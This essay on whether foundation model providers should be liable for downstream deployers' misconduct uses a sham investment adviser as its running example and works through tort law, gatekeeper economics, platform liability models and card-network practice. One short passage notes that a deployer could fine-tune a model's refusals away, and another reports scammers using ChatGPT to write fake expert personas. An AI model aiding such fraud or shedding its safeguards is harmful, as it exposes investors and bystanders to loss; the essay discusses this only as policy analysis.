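# Should foundation model providers be penalised for what their downstream deployers do?

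## Providers, deployers and the kinds of penalty at issue

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt or build on for many tasks. The provider is the company that builds and supplies the model. A deployer is a business that uses the model in its own product or operations, and a large provider has thousands of them. Some deployers use the model to break the law, and regulators and courts can already sanction them for it. The open question is whether the provider should also be liable, under a separate rule, in a scheme of tiered liability. Securities brokers, exporters and banks that serve merchants already work under such schemes. The usual argument for them is that a supplier can act as a gatekeeper, preventing a customer's wrongdoing by refusing or withdrawing its service.

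Suppose a small firm that presents itself as an investment adviser buys access to a foundation model through an API (a paid connection to the provider's servers) and puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about retirement savings, then steers clients towards a fund that does not exist, and the firm keeps the money they send.

Regulators regularly encounter firms of this sort, whether or not AI is involved. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged 38 entities with posing as legitimate advisers. The firms allegedly listed offices in Colorado where they had no presence and named auditors that appear in no public registry, according to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026). The charges concern false paperwork and do not depend on what software the firms used.

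### The supply chain

The provider trained the model, decides what it should refuse, and can close an account. It can also learn a lot from the text its servers process. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned groups from ChatGPT, probably based in Cambodia and Nigeria, that posed as investment firms. Operators in one Cambodian scheme had the model write biographies for invented investment experts, pasted in what appeared to be messages from their targets, and asked for a reply in the expert's voice. These groups used ChatGPT directly rather than through a product they had built on it, so they were not deployers, but traffic from a deployer posing as an investment adviser might look much the same. The scammers mostly asked for simple work, such as translation, that honest firms also want. A small fraud would give the provider even less evidence. When the SEC (2026)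 charged Joel Sofia, an unregistered adviser in New Jersey, it alleged that he lied to at least three clients over three and a half years.

Many deployers buy through a cloud reseller, a computing company that offers the provider's model alongside its own services. The reseller holds the billing details and can cut the customer off, while the provider may know the customer only through the reseller. Providers try to address this by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who come through cloud companies and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of their products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require businesses to get approval from OpenAI before giving third parties direct access to its models.

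The deployer sees the most, because it knows that the fund is fictitious, writes the assistant's instructions, picks the clients and controls the bank account. The end user, who types into the chat box, sees only the answers. Anthropic requires deployers to tell people that AI produced their investment advice, but not to name Anthropic or the model, so a client may never learn whose model it was. The client is usually also the victim, but if a man puts his mother's savings into the fund on the assistant's advice, the victim is his mother, who never used the assistant.

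### Four grounds for making the provider pay

One ground on which a defrauded client or a regulator might pursue the provider is the provider's own defective design. For example, the model might invent past returns, or forge account statements on request when a competently built model would refuse. Because the complaint is about the provider's product, it could succeed even if the adviser using the model was honest, since invented returns can ruin an honest firm's clients too. Product liability, the body of law on defective goods, is the natural basis for such a claim, but *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) points to lingering doubt about whether AI counts as a "product" when teams of people continuously manage and service it.

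Another ground is careless supply, where the provider opened the account without finding out who the customer was, or overlooked signs that a reasonable company would have followed up. The obstacle, as Choi explains, is that American courts generally recognise no duty to stop third parties from doing harm. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had custody of the wrongdoer or actively enhanced the danger. A client's lawyer would have to argue that selling a fraudster an AI sales tool that writes fluently and can run continuously enhances the danger.

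Knowing assistance requires more, because the provider's staff must have understood what the adviser was doing and kept serving it. The leading American comparison is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court considered whether social media companies had aided the terrorist group ISIS through their recommendation systems. The companies won, partly because it was difficult to show that they knew of their platforms' role in the specific attack. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson expects anyone who sues the maker of a model to face the same difficulty.

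The remaining ground is responsibility purely for another's act. The provider is liable for the adviser's fraud because of the relationship between them, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Employers similarly share liability for what their employees do negligently in the course of the job. Deployers are customers rather than employees, so extending the idea to them would probably require a statute.

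Careless supply, knowing assistance and responsibility for another's act all depend on the deployer's conduct. Defective design does not, yet public argument often conflates it with the others. Even Henderson's article starts from the combined question of who is liable when safeguards fail and someone uses the model for harm. That question covers both the provider's engineering and somebody else's crime. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a model forges documents too readily, the provider should repair it for every customer. If the model is sound and the customer is a criminal, repairing the model would achieve little, whereas checking the customer or watching the account more closely would help.

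### Strict liability, negligence and knowledge

A legislature that wants to penalise providers must also choose how much fault to require. Under strict liability, a provider is responsible for harm whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it is responsible only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a knowledge standard, it is responsible only if it knew, or had clear reason to know, of the customer's violation.

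Invented figures show how much these standards differ. The sham adviser takes $100,000 a month from its clients for five months. At the end of the third month, a client sends the provider the firm's name and the forged statements. The provider does nothing for two more months, then closes the account. In this example, the provider must pay for any losses that fall within the standard.

Under strict liability the provider owes $500,000, and checking would have reduced its share of the loss only by stopping the fraud. Under the knowledge standard it owes $200,000, for the two months after the client's letter, and would probably owe nothing if the client had never written.

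Under negligence, the amount the provider owes depends on what a jury thinks a reasonable provider would have done. It owes $500,000 if a reasonable provider would have turned the firm away at the start, $400,000 if a reasonable provider would have noticed the pattern after a month, and again $200,000 if only the letter should have prompted action. A know-your-customer check (verifying who a customer is and what it will do with the service) at the start would not necessarily have caught this customer. The 38 entities in the SEC's case had filings on the SEC's website until the agency removed them, so a provider that only looked for a filing would have found one.

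Choi explains that reasonable care is an objective standard, and that following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry takes too few precautions. Courts judge doctors and lawyers more leniently, by the established customs of their profession. In the adviser's case, if no provider looks into the background of investment advisers, a custom-based standard would clear the defendant, while a jury applying reasonable care might not. Choi thinks custom is arguably the better fit for AI while practices are still changing fast.

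Choi is also sceptical of strict liability. In theory, it forces the party that knows most about a risk to use that knowledge or pay for the harm. If AI companies do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, that benefit disappears and the rule works only as a deterrent penalty. The knowledge standard has a different weakness, since it can reward a company for not looking for problems.

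The standards of fault only partly match the grounds of responsibility. A claim for careless supply requires negligence, and one for knowing assistance requires knowledge. Responsibility for another's act is strict, so the provider can be liable without being at fault, although someone must still prove the adviser's fraud. Product liability is strict in name, but Choi observes that courts now decide most of it by asking what was reasonable.

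### Fines, damages, private charges and bans

A fine goes to the state, and a regulator can often impose one without showing that anybody suffered a loss, just as a driver who runs a red light gets a ticket even if the junction was empty. Choi uses the driver example to show the limit of negligence law, under which nobody has a claim until someone is injured. Damages go to the victim, who must prove both the injury and its cause.

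This difference has a large practical effect in cases of investment fraud. American courts often dismiss negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without bodily injury or property damage. A minority of courts allow such claims where they can confine liability to an identifiable group, and there are exceptions, notably for professional malpractice. The defrauded clients, who have lost only money, can sue the adviser for fraud, but a claim that the provider was careless in supplying the adviser could fail even if everyone agreed that it was. This limit does not apply to fines unless the legislature includes it.

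Private charges arise under contracts between businesses. Card networks, for instance, charge banks for fraud among the merchants those banks serve. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off its customers, but it has no comparable schedule of charges for them.

Losing a licence or the right to trade can be the heaviest sanction, even though it takes no money directly. Regulators often combine it with payments. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) reports a settlement in which Dannie Zhabilov agreed to hand over about $1,578,000 in gains and interest, pay a civil penalty of $136,000, and stay out of penny stocks for three years. The civil penalty was less than a tenth of the gains and interest. The SEC also wants civil penalties against the 38 sham advisers, and orders that would stop them from filing as exempt advisers, the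 status that had lent them credibility.

How much a fine deters depends on who owes it. The SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) records that a federal court in Colorado entered judgment against another purported adviser in June 2026. Nicholson's *SEC Wins $1.18M Default Judgment Over Fabricated Form ADV Disclosures* reports that the penalty was $1,182,254 and that the firm had never appeared in court or answered the complaint. Such a firm may well be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay, so a fine would deter it only weakly. A large provider could pay a million dollars without much trouble, and an order to stop selling would deter it far more.

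### What supply contracts do now

Providers have already allocated much of this risk by contract, mostly to their customers, and they do so partly through usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit fraud. Anthropic also requires a qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, to review any personalised recommendation to buy or sell a specific investment before it reaches the client. OpenAI forbids tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The sham adviser therefore breaks several of these rules. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats OpenAI's rule as one way model makers shift liability to users.

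Providers and customers also allocate liability through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property, but offers no other indemnity. The customer must cover Anthropic for claims over the customer's inputs and over uses that violate the usage policy. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement goes further, requiring the customer to cover any claim related to the customer's own applications. On paper, then, if a defrauded client sued either provider, the loss would ultimately fall on the adviser.

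Both companies also cap their liability to the customer, usually at the fees for the previous twelve months. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and neither company applies its cap to indemnities. The monitoring site ConductAtlas found that OpenAI's January 2026 agreement still had the twelve-month limit.

The cap on Anthropic's liability hurts honest deployers most. A properly licensed advisory firm that spends $20,000 a year on Anthropic's API might face a $2 million claim because the model invented figures that the firm's reviewer missed. Its contract would let it recover at most $20,000 from Anthropic, even if the model caused the loss. If the claim arose from the firm's breach of the usage policy and its clients sued Anthropic, the firm's liability to Anthropic would be uncapped.

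These clauses bind only the parties who agreed to them. Neither the defrauded client nor the SEC signed the provider's contract, so the cap does not limit what a court could award the client or what a regulator could demand. The adviser's promise to reimburse the provider is worth no more than the adviser can pay. The indemnity in Anthropic's terms also does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, so if a statute made careless supply an offence in itself, Anthropic would arguably have to bear the cost. OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity clause has no such exclusion, though a court might still refuse to let a company pass on a penalty for its own offence.

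### Deployers that modify the model

So far the adviser has used the model unmodified, but it could also change the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, reserve the term "downstream developer" for those who modify someone else's foundation model. Methods include fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) and scaffolding (building software around the model that gives it tools or lets it carry out longer tasks). The line between using a model and modifying it is not very sharp in practice. An adviser that writes a page of instructions has changed little, but one that connects the model to a client database and a bulk messaging service has arguably built a scaffold.

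Modification can undo the provider's precautions. If the provider trained the model to refuse requests for forged statements, the adviser might fine-tune the refusals away. Williams and colleagues point out that modification can also undermine precautions by accident, because a legitimate improvement in a model's abilities may make it more useful for harm. They describe a split in knowledge that complicates any penalty, since the modifier may know too little about the underlying model to test its changes properly, and the provider cannot foresee every change that thousands of customers might make.

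Fine-tuning affects each ground of responsibility differently. It weakens a design claim, because the model that did the damage is no longer quite the one the provider designed. Choi thinks a provider has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable when third parties have retrained the model and it behaves substantially differently, and Stanford HAI raises the possibility that fine-tuning breaks the causal link to the harm altogether. But Choi cautions that courts have sometimes treated hijacking of a system as a foreseeable form of attack. A claim of careless supply may become easier to argue if the provider sold the fine-tuning service and ran the job on its own machines, because it then had the adviser's training examples. With open weights (a model's parameters, released for anyone to download and run), the adviser can fine-tune the model on its own computers, and the provider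 has no account to inspect or close.

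## The economics of penalising a supplier for its customers' wrongs

Economists judge a penalty mainly by how it changes behaviour. If the law made model providers pay for their deployers' frauds, a provider could check its customers more carefully, monitor their traffic, raise its prices or turn some customers away. Some of these responses would prevent fraud cheaply, while others would mostly hurt honest businesses. Legal scholars and economists have tried since the 1980s to work out which responses to expect, usually by studying accountants, internet hosts or online marketplaces, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

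### When a supplier makes a useful gatekeeper

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the standard conditions in *Gatekeepers* (1986). Kraakman starts from the view that the law should normally punish the wrongdoer directly. A fraudster can prevent the fraud for nothing by not committing it, whereas anyone else has to spend money to detect it. Enlisting a gatekeeper makes sense only if four conditions hold:

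- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state could realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little incentive of its own to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers it could turn to.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

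A provider that sells to a sham investment adviser meets some of these conditions better than others. Its incentives are mixed because it earns money from the adviser but also has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI already bans scammers voluntarily. It meets the reliability condition least well. An adviser that loses one account can open another elsewhere, and even a penalty that covered every commercial provider would not stop the adviser from running an open-weight model on its own computers. The cost of detection depends on how well a provider can tell a fraudster's traffic from an honest firm's.

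Hamdani (2002) uses similar reasoning in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, an article on internet service providers, and would limit liability to companies that can prevent the wrong at a reasonably low cost. Without that limit, the makers of personal computers, browsers and modems could in theory all be liable for what people do online. A model provider can close the adviser's account, which the maker of the adviser's laptop cannot do.

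The condition about deterrence often holds because wrongdoers cannot pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this judgment-proof problem in 1986, and *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) relies heavily on it to argue that online platforms should be liable. Suppose a deployer has a 1% chance of causing $20,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $200. If it could remove the risk by spending $100, it should. But if it owns only $3,000, it can lose no more than that, however large the fine. Its expected payment is then $30, so it has no financial reason to spend the $100.

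The problem gets worse when offenders are hard to catch. Economists usually recommend raising the penalty to make up for those who escape, so if regulators catch one offender in four, the penalty for $20,000 of harm should be $80,000. Few small firms could pay that. Other offenders could pay but cannot be forced to. Spier and Van Loo give the example of Russian companies that US prosecutors charged over interference in the 2016 election. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2020 because the companies would have faced no meaningful punishment if convicted.

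This problem seems likely to be common among AI deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that they tend to be smaller and less technically capable than model developers, although they adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs. Liability may even encourage companies to be small. Spier and Van Loo cite a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, which found that rising liability risk increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980, when American liability law was changing fast. Spier and Van Loo take this as evidence that liability does not crush small firms. We would also expect this increase if companies were moving hazardous work into firms with little to lose.

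### Why a fully liable provider refuses too many customers

If the deployer cannot pay, a legislature might make the provider pay for all of the harm. Economists tend to favour strict liability for direct wrongdoers, because the wrongdoers then decide which precautions are worth the cost and the court only has to measure the harm.

Hamdani argues that this reasoning fails for suppliers. A direct wrongdoer receives the benefits of its activity and pays for the harm, so it weighs one against the other. A supplier receives only its fee, so if it must pay for all the harm, it will give too little weight to what its customers lose when it refuses to serve them.

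Suppose a deployer's use of a model creates $1,000 of value after running costs. The provider keeps $50 as its margin, and the other $950 goes to the deployer and its users. There is again a 1% chance of $20,000 of harm. The expected harm is $200, so the service has an expected net gain of $800. But a provider liable for all the harm compares its $50 margin with $200 of expected penalties, and refuses the customer unless it can raise its price by at least $150.

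The service is worth having as long as expected harm stays below $1,000, which means a risk of up to 5% of a $20,000 harm. At its current price, the fully liable provider accepts a risk of only 0.25%, at which expected harm is $50. It therefore turns away every deployer whose risk is between 0.25% and 5%, even though serving them does more good than harm on average.

The same problem can distort how a supplier monitors the customers it keeps. In Hamdani's main example, a website owner posts photographs worth 200 each, and one in ten infringes copyright, causing harm of 1,000. Two screening tools are available, each costing 20 per photograph. Tool A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. Tool B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones.

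An owner who runs the site on its own computers, and who is liable for infringement, gains 100 per photograph with no screening, 120 with tool A and 110 with tool B. The owner therefore chooses A, which is also best for society. If the owner instead pays a hosting company a flat fee and the host is liable, the host expects to pay 100 per photograph with no screening, 70 with tool A and 60 with tool B, so it chooses B. Out of every 100 photographs, B removes one more infringing photograph and nine more lawful ones than A would have.

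In principle, the two companies could solve this by contract. Switching from B to A is worth 20 per photograph to the owner and costs the host only 10, so the owner could pay the host to switch. Hamdani gives several reasons why such deals are rare. Customers often cannot see how a supplier screens. Microsoft's Hotmail, for instance, blocked some outgoing messages for months before users learned that a spam filter was responsible. A promise to monitor lightly can also hurt the supplier in court. When the Church of Scientology's publishing arm sued the hosting company Netcom over copyright, the publisher cited Netcom's advertising, which promised a service free of regulation, although the court was not persuaded.

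Competition somewhat limits over-refusal, since a supplier that refuses too many customers loses business to its rivals. But customers choose an internet host mainly for its price and quality, and the best host may be the most cautious. A host known for light monitoring would also attract people with something to hide, raising its expected penalties and therefore its prices. An AI provider that advertised easy sign-up and few questions would probably have the same problem.

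### Charging risky customers more

A fully liable provider could keep serving the deployer in the example by charging it more. If the provider adds $200 to the price, it makes its usual $50 after expected penalties, and the deployer and its users still gain $750. The provider could do this for any deployer whose expected harm is less than $1,000, so it would serve exactly the customers it should. Insurers similarly charge riskier drivers higher premiums.

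This works only if the provider knows each customer's risk and the customer can pay. A charity that uses a model to give free housing advice may create $950 of benefit for its users but not have $200 to spare. The more general problem is that risky customers are hard to identify, because fraudsters try hard to look like other customers.

Suppose that 100 deployers apply and the provider cannot tell them apart. Five are fraudsters, each with a 20% chance of causing $20,000 of harm. The other 95 are harmless. Total expected harm is $20,000, or again $200 per customer. Among the honest deployers, 45 would pay up to $100 more than the current price, 35 would pay up to $300 more, and 15 would pay up to $900 more. The fraudsters would pay any of these amounts, because fraud is lucrative.

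| Price increase | Customers who stay | Provider's total margin | Expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $300 | 55 | $19,250 | $20,000 |
| $900 | 20 | $19,000 | $20,000 |

Each price increase drives out honest customers while the fraudsters stay, and no increase covers the penalties. A provider that had to pay for all the harm would therefore close the service to everyone. Closing it would prevent $20,000 of harm, but the honest deployers would lose $28,500 of benefit and the provider would lose $4,750 of margin on them, a total of $33,250.

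Spier and Van Loo describe an earlier model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier in which gun makers must pay when their customers shoot somebody. If criminals will pay more for a gun than hunters will, a higher price drives out hunters faster than criminals, and the market may eventually disappear. Hay and Spier conclude that in such cases it could be better not to hold the manufacturer liable at all.

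When liability raises a provider's prices, its effect depends on which customers leave first. In slides for a conference at the US Federal Trade Commission, Spier (2023) argues that this liability is useful if harmful businesses are on the verge of leaving, because the higher price deters them. If safe businesses are on the verge of leaving, Spier argues, the platform should bear less than the full harm. Harmful customers of AI providers probably differ in how readily they would leave. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message might leave as soon as the price rose, while an investment fraudster who takes $100,000 a month would hardly notice.

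One clear advantage of full liability is that it gives the provider a strong reason to look for a good way to screen customers. In the example of the 100 deployers, suppose a know-your-customer check costing $40 per applicant could pick out the five fraudsters. The provider would run it, because after spending $4,000 on checks it would still make $750 from the 95 honest customers. The harm would disappear and no honest customer would lose access. If a fully liable provider cannot find a good check, however, it shuts out honest customers.

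### Scaling the penalty down

Reducing the penalty can also correct the provider's incentives. In the single-deployer example, the provider receives 5% of the value, so suppose it also pays 5% of the harm, or $1,000. At a 1% risk, its expected penalty is $10, which is less than its $50 margin, so it serves the deployer without raising its price. It would refuse only if the risk exceeded 5%, which is the right cut-off. In general, a provider that receives a given share of the value and pays the same share of the harm will serve a customer whenever the total value exceeds the total expected harm.

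Hamdani thinks this remedy works only when the supplier loses money each time it refuses something. An auction site does, because it takes a percentage of each sale. A host that charges a flat fee loses nothing by deleting one photograph, so even a tiny penalty is a reason to delete it, at least until customers start to leave. AI providers fall in between. Closing an account costs a provider its whole margin on that customer. Blocking a single request costs it nothing if the customer pays a flat subscription, and very little if the customer pays by the amount of text, because the fee depends on the answer's length, not its value.

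The right scale also varies from customer to customer. If the provider earns the same $50 from a deployer that creates $2,000 of value, its share is only 2.5%. The correct cut-off for that deployer is a 10% risk, but a penalty of 5% of the harm would still lead the provider to refuse at a 5% risk. Whoever sets the penalty would therefore need to know a lot about the provider's business. Hamdani acknowledges that this loses some of the simplicity that made strict liability attractive.

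A small penalty also gives the supplier little reason to pay for monitoring, a drawback Hamdani does not discuss. In the example of the 100 deployers, setting the penalty at 5% of harm reduces the provider's expected penalties from $20,000 to $1,000, so it can serve everyone at the current price. But it would no longer spend $4,000 on the check that identifies the fraudsters, even though the check would prevent $20,000 of harm.

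Hamdani's own figures show the same thing. If the host receives 10% of the website's revenue, Hamdani calculates that the penalty must be no more than 200 to keep the host from preferring the careless tool B to the accurate tool A. At 200, however, the host would break even by not screening at all and lose 11 per photograph by using tool A. Tool A becomes cheaper than not screening only when the penalty exceeds 420, and by then the host prefers tool B. No single penalty in this example leads the host to choose the best tool.

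### Notice, appeals and standards of monitoring

Hamdani's second remedy is to regulate the relationship between the supplier and its customers. The law could require a host to tell a customer immediately when it removes something. The customer could then explain why the material was lawful, and the host might become more careful once its mistakes were visible. American law already does this partly for copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a host from its customers' claims over wrongful removal only if it notifies them of the removal and lets them dispute it. An equivalent rule for AI would require a provider that closes a deployer's account to give its reasons and hear an appeal.

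Under such a rule, fraudsters could learn what to hide by reading what the provider had noticed. The rule also doesn't change the provider's incentives. A provider that expects $200 in penalties from a customer worth $50 to it has little reason to restore the account, even if the customer has a good explanation, unless that explanation reduces the expected penalty.

The third remedy is for the state to decide how much monitoring is enough. A regulator can do this in advance, or a court can do it afterwards under a negligence standard. A supplier that meets the standard owes nothing for the wrongs its monitoring misses, so it gains nothing by monitoring more. If the standard were a $20 check on each customer, the provider in the first example would run the check, keep $30 of its margin and serve the deployer. However, victims of wrongs the check missed could not recover their losses from the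 provider.

Hamdani does not take a firm position on whether regulators or courts should set the standard. A written rule gives suppliers more certainty. Suppliers who do not know what a court will demand tend to take excessive precautions, and Hamdani expects this problem to be worse among suppliers than among direct wrongdoers because suppliers ignore part of the cost. But a written rule may be out of date by the time anyone applies it, and courts can adjust more easily as technology improves. Both concerns seem serious for AI, where models change every few months.

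A knowledge standard would also prevent most excessive refusals, but it can reward suppliers for not looking, so Hamdani would accept one only alongside a duty to monitor. Who should look for a wrong depends on what kind it is. Copyright owners can often recognise their own work better than a host can, so Hamdani thinks it reasonable to leave detection to them. No outside party is similarly placed to find child sexual abuse material, so the host should search for it. Ongoing investment fraud is closer to the second case, because clients usually discover it only after their money has gone.

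In any case, Hamdani would limit liability to wrongs that existing technology can easily identify. For example, an auction site can find software that the seller has labelled "pirated", but it cannot tell whether the signature on a photograph of Michael Jordan is genuine, because it never handles the photograph.

### The case for liability despite these problems

Spier and Van Loo accept that a platform facing excessive liability might remove too much. They argue that this risk should affect the standard of fault and the size of damages, but does not justify immunity. They think American law has made the opposite mistake by in effect setting damages at zero for most of the harm that people do through online platforms. Platforms often profit from bad actors, who bring in fees, advertising revenue or attention. They can also now screen users automatically on a scale that was impossible in the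 1990s, when Congress granted much of this immunity.

Their case is strongest when the victims are bystanders. A platform that endangers its own users may lose them, so it has some commercial reason to protect them, but none to protect people who never use it. Many people harmed through AI models are in that position, like the mother whose son put her savings into the sham adviser's fund. Even the adviser's own clients, who may not know whose model they are using, cannot switch to a safer one.

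To avoid excessive removal, Spier and Van Loo suggest negligence rules, notice and appeals for users, and damages equal to the *net* harm, meaning the harm minus the benefits to people other than the platform. In one of their examples, some content causes harm of 40, benefits users by 15 and earns the platform 30. The content should stay because the total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. A platform that had to pay the full 40 would remove it to avoid losing 10. If damages were 25 (40 minus 15), the platform would keep it and make 5.

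The harm in the example is certain, but the calculation is harder when harm is rare. Suppose there are 100 deployers like the one in the first example, each creating $950 of benefit for itself and its users, and on average one of them causes $20,000 of harm. The benefits to others total $95,000, so there is no net harm and the provider should pay nothing. But a court would normally see only the deployer that caused the harm. If it subtracted only that deployer's $950 from the $20,000, it would charge the provider $19,050. The provider earns just $5,000 from all 100 deployers, so it would turn them all away. Net-harm damages therefore solve the problem only if the court or legislature also counts the benefits created by the many deployers that never appear in a lawsuit.

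Many victims never sue, because they do not know who is responsible or because a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. Where that happens, Spier and Van Loo think damages should exceed the harm in the cases that do reach court. They also want the wrongdoer to pay first, with the platform covering what remains.

Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, analyse this last idea formally. In their model, a platform connects users with businesses, some of which are more harmful than others. If the businesses can pay for all the harm they cause, the platform need not be liable. If they cannot, making the platform pay the shortfall encourages it to raise its prices and audit businesses, which deters or blocks more of the harmful ones. Under such a rule, if a deployer with $3,000 caused $20,000 of harm, the provider would owe $17,000. The best level of liability depends on whether dealing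 with the businesses requires users' consent, how much of the harm users take into account, and whether others can observe the platform's efforts, so it is not always the whole shortfall.

Competition between platforms can sometimes replace liability. In one case from Spier's slides, two platforms compete for users who care about safety, and higher prices would drive out harmful businesses. Liability is unnecessary if the platforms are otherwise similar, because they then compete on safety, but it is needed if they are very different, because users do not switch easily. For AI providers, competition would be a weak substitute for liability wherever the people at risk cannot see or choose the model behind the product.

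Economists disagree about whether a supplier should pay for harm it could not have prevented. Hamdani assumes it should not, because the penalty is meant to stop misconduct, not to shrink the supplier's business. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, see some value in the penalty's effect on the size of the business. In Spier and Van Loo's summary, strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions, but strict liability is preferable because it leads to a more efficient scale. A model by James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang, which Spier and Van Loo also cite, gives more support to Hamdani's worry. In that model, platforms can remove too much content under either rule because they do not receive the full benefit of what they host.

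Liability for the platform may also make its customers less careful. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods* (Zennyo, 2023) models a marketplace that can choose how much liability to share with its sellers. It chooses none, because sellers invest less in safety when the marketplace shares their liability. If the law forces it to share, consumers may end up better or worse off. They are less likely to benefit when sellers are judgment-proof, which seems at odds with the usual argument for holding someone other than the wrongdoer liable. But the gains grow if the marketplace can invest in screening out such sellers, because liability encourages it to do so. This fits the example of the 100 deployers, where full liability was valuable only when a good check existed.

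Liability does not necessarily raise prices. Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2025), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, study platforms that sell goods infringing intellectual property, and find that liability can raise or lower the platform's commission, depending on how screening affects the number of sales. Liability can also increase or reduce innovation. Spier and Van Loo cite a 1993 study of American manufacturers by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in which research spending rose with liability risk when that risk was low or moderate, and fell when it was high.

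### When provider and deployer each add safety

A provider chooses which customers to serve, how closely to monitor them and how safe to make its model. The deployer can then add its own safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work on accidents to argue that when several parties can each reduce harm, a rule that leaves one of them free of liability encourages that party to invest too little in safety.

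*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen. In its economic model, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They correspond roughly to a provider and a deployer that modifies the model. The generalist first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

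In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Call the level that the generalist reaches *g* and the final level *s*. Suppose that revenue equals *s*, that each company receives half, and that the cost of adding safety is the square of the amount added. The two profits are then:

- Generalist: *s*/2 − *g*²
- Specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until the next small improvement costs as much as it earns. Each unit of safety earns it 0.5, and the cost of the next unit is twice the amount already added, so it stops after adding 0.25. The generalist knows that its own choice won't change this amount, so it makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

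Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule lets the generalist contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to meet it. The specialist would then have to add 0.4 at a cost of 0.16. Its half of the revenue is 0.2, so it would still make a profit of 0.04 and stay in business. The generalist would receive 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before. It therefore invests nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

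The generalist did not have this option before the rule. If it had contributed nothing then, the specialist would have added only 0.25, and the generalist's half of the revenue would have been 0.125. The floor guarantees the generalist a safer product than the specialist would have chosen to build alone.

A floor of 0.25 on the generalist prevents this. The generalist has to make its original contribution, the specialist again finds it worthwhile to add 0.25, and safety returns to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues also give an example in which higher floors, 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the finished product, leave both companies earning more than they did without regulation.

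| Floors | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 on specialist, 0.25 on generalist | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1 on specialist, 0.5 on generalist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The companies could not have reached the last result on their own. Each would benefit if both invested more, but once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would save money by doing less than it had promised. The floors make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

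With these numbers, a floor on the specialist alone backfires only between 0.375 and 0.5, where safety falls to the level of the floor. A lower floor has no effect, because the generalist would earn less by contributing nothing than by investing as before. A higher floor raises safety, although the specialist bears most of the cost. At a floor of 0.6, for instance, the generalist contributes only about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from giving up.

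These calculations fix the revenue share at one half. In the full model, the two companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the floors. In one worked example, a floor of 0.49 on the specialist raises the generalist's share from half to about 88% and lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that safety can also fall without this bargaining. For any fixed division in which both companies receive something, some weak floor on the specialist alone will reduce safety.

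The economic model concerns minimum safety levels, not fines for misconduct. Nobody in it commits fraud, and both companies earn more when the product is safer. It therefore has little bearing on the sham adviser, which would remove the provider's safeguards if it could. It is more relevant to an honest deployer, such as a licensed advisory firm that has to catch the foundation model's invented figures before they reach a client. If the law penalises only the firm for such errors, the provider may leave more of the checking to the firm.

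## Card acquiring: banks charged for their merchants' fraud and disputes

Card networks have used a form of tiered liability for more than twenty years. When a merchant submits fraudulent or illegal payments, the network can charge the bank that connected the merchant to it, often without considering whether the bank was careless. Some charges depend on the total fraud among a bank's merchants, and others on whether a particular merchant sold something illegal or offensive.

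### Discipline by contract

Suppose a customer buys a $60 pair of shoes online with a Visa card. The bank that gave the customer the card is the issuer. The shop has an account with an acquirer, the bank or processor that connects merchants to a card network and is responsible to the network for them. Many merchants deal only with a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal, which may rely on an acquiring bank. Visa runs the network between the issuer and the acquirer and usually has no contract with the shop. When merchants want to know their obligations, Visa refers them to their agreement with the acquirer.

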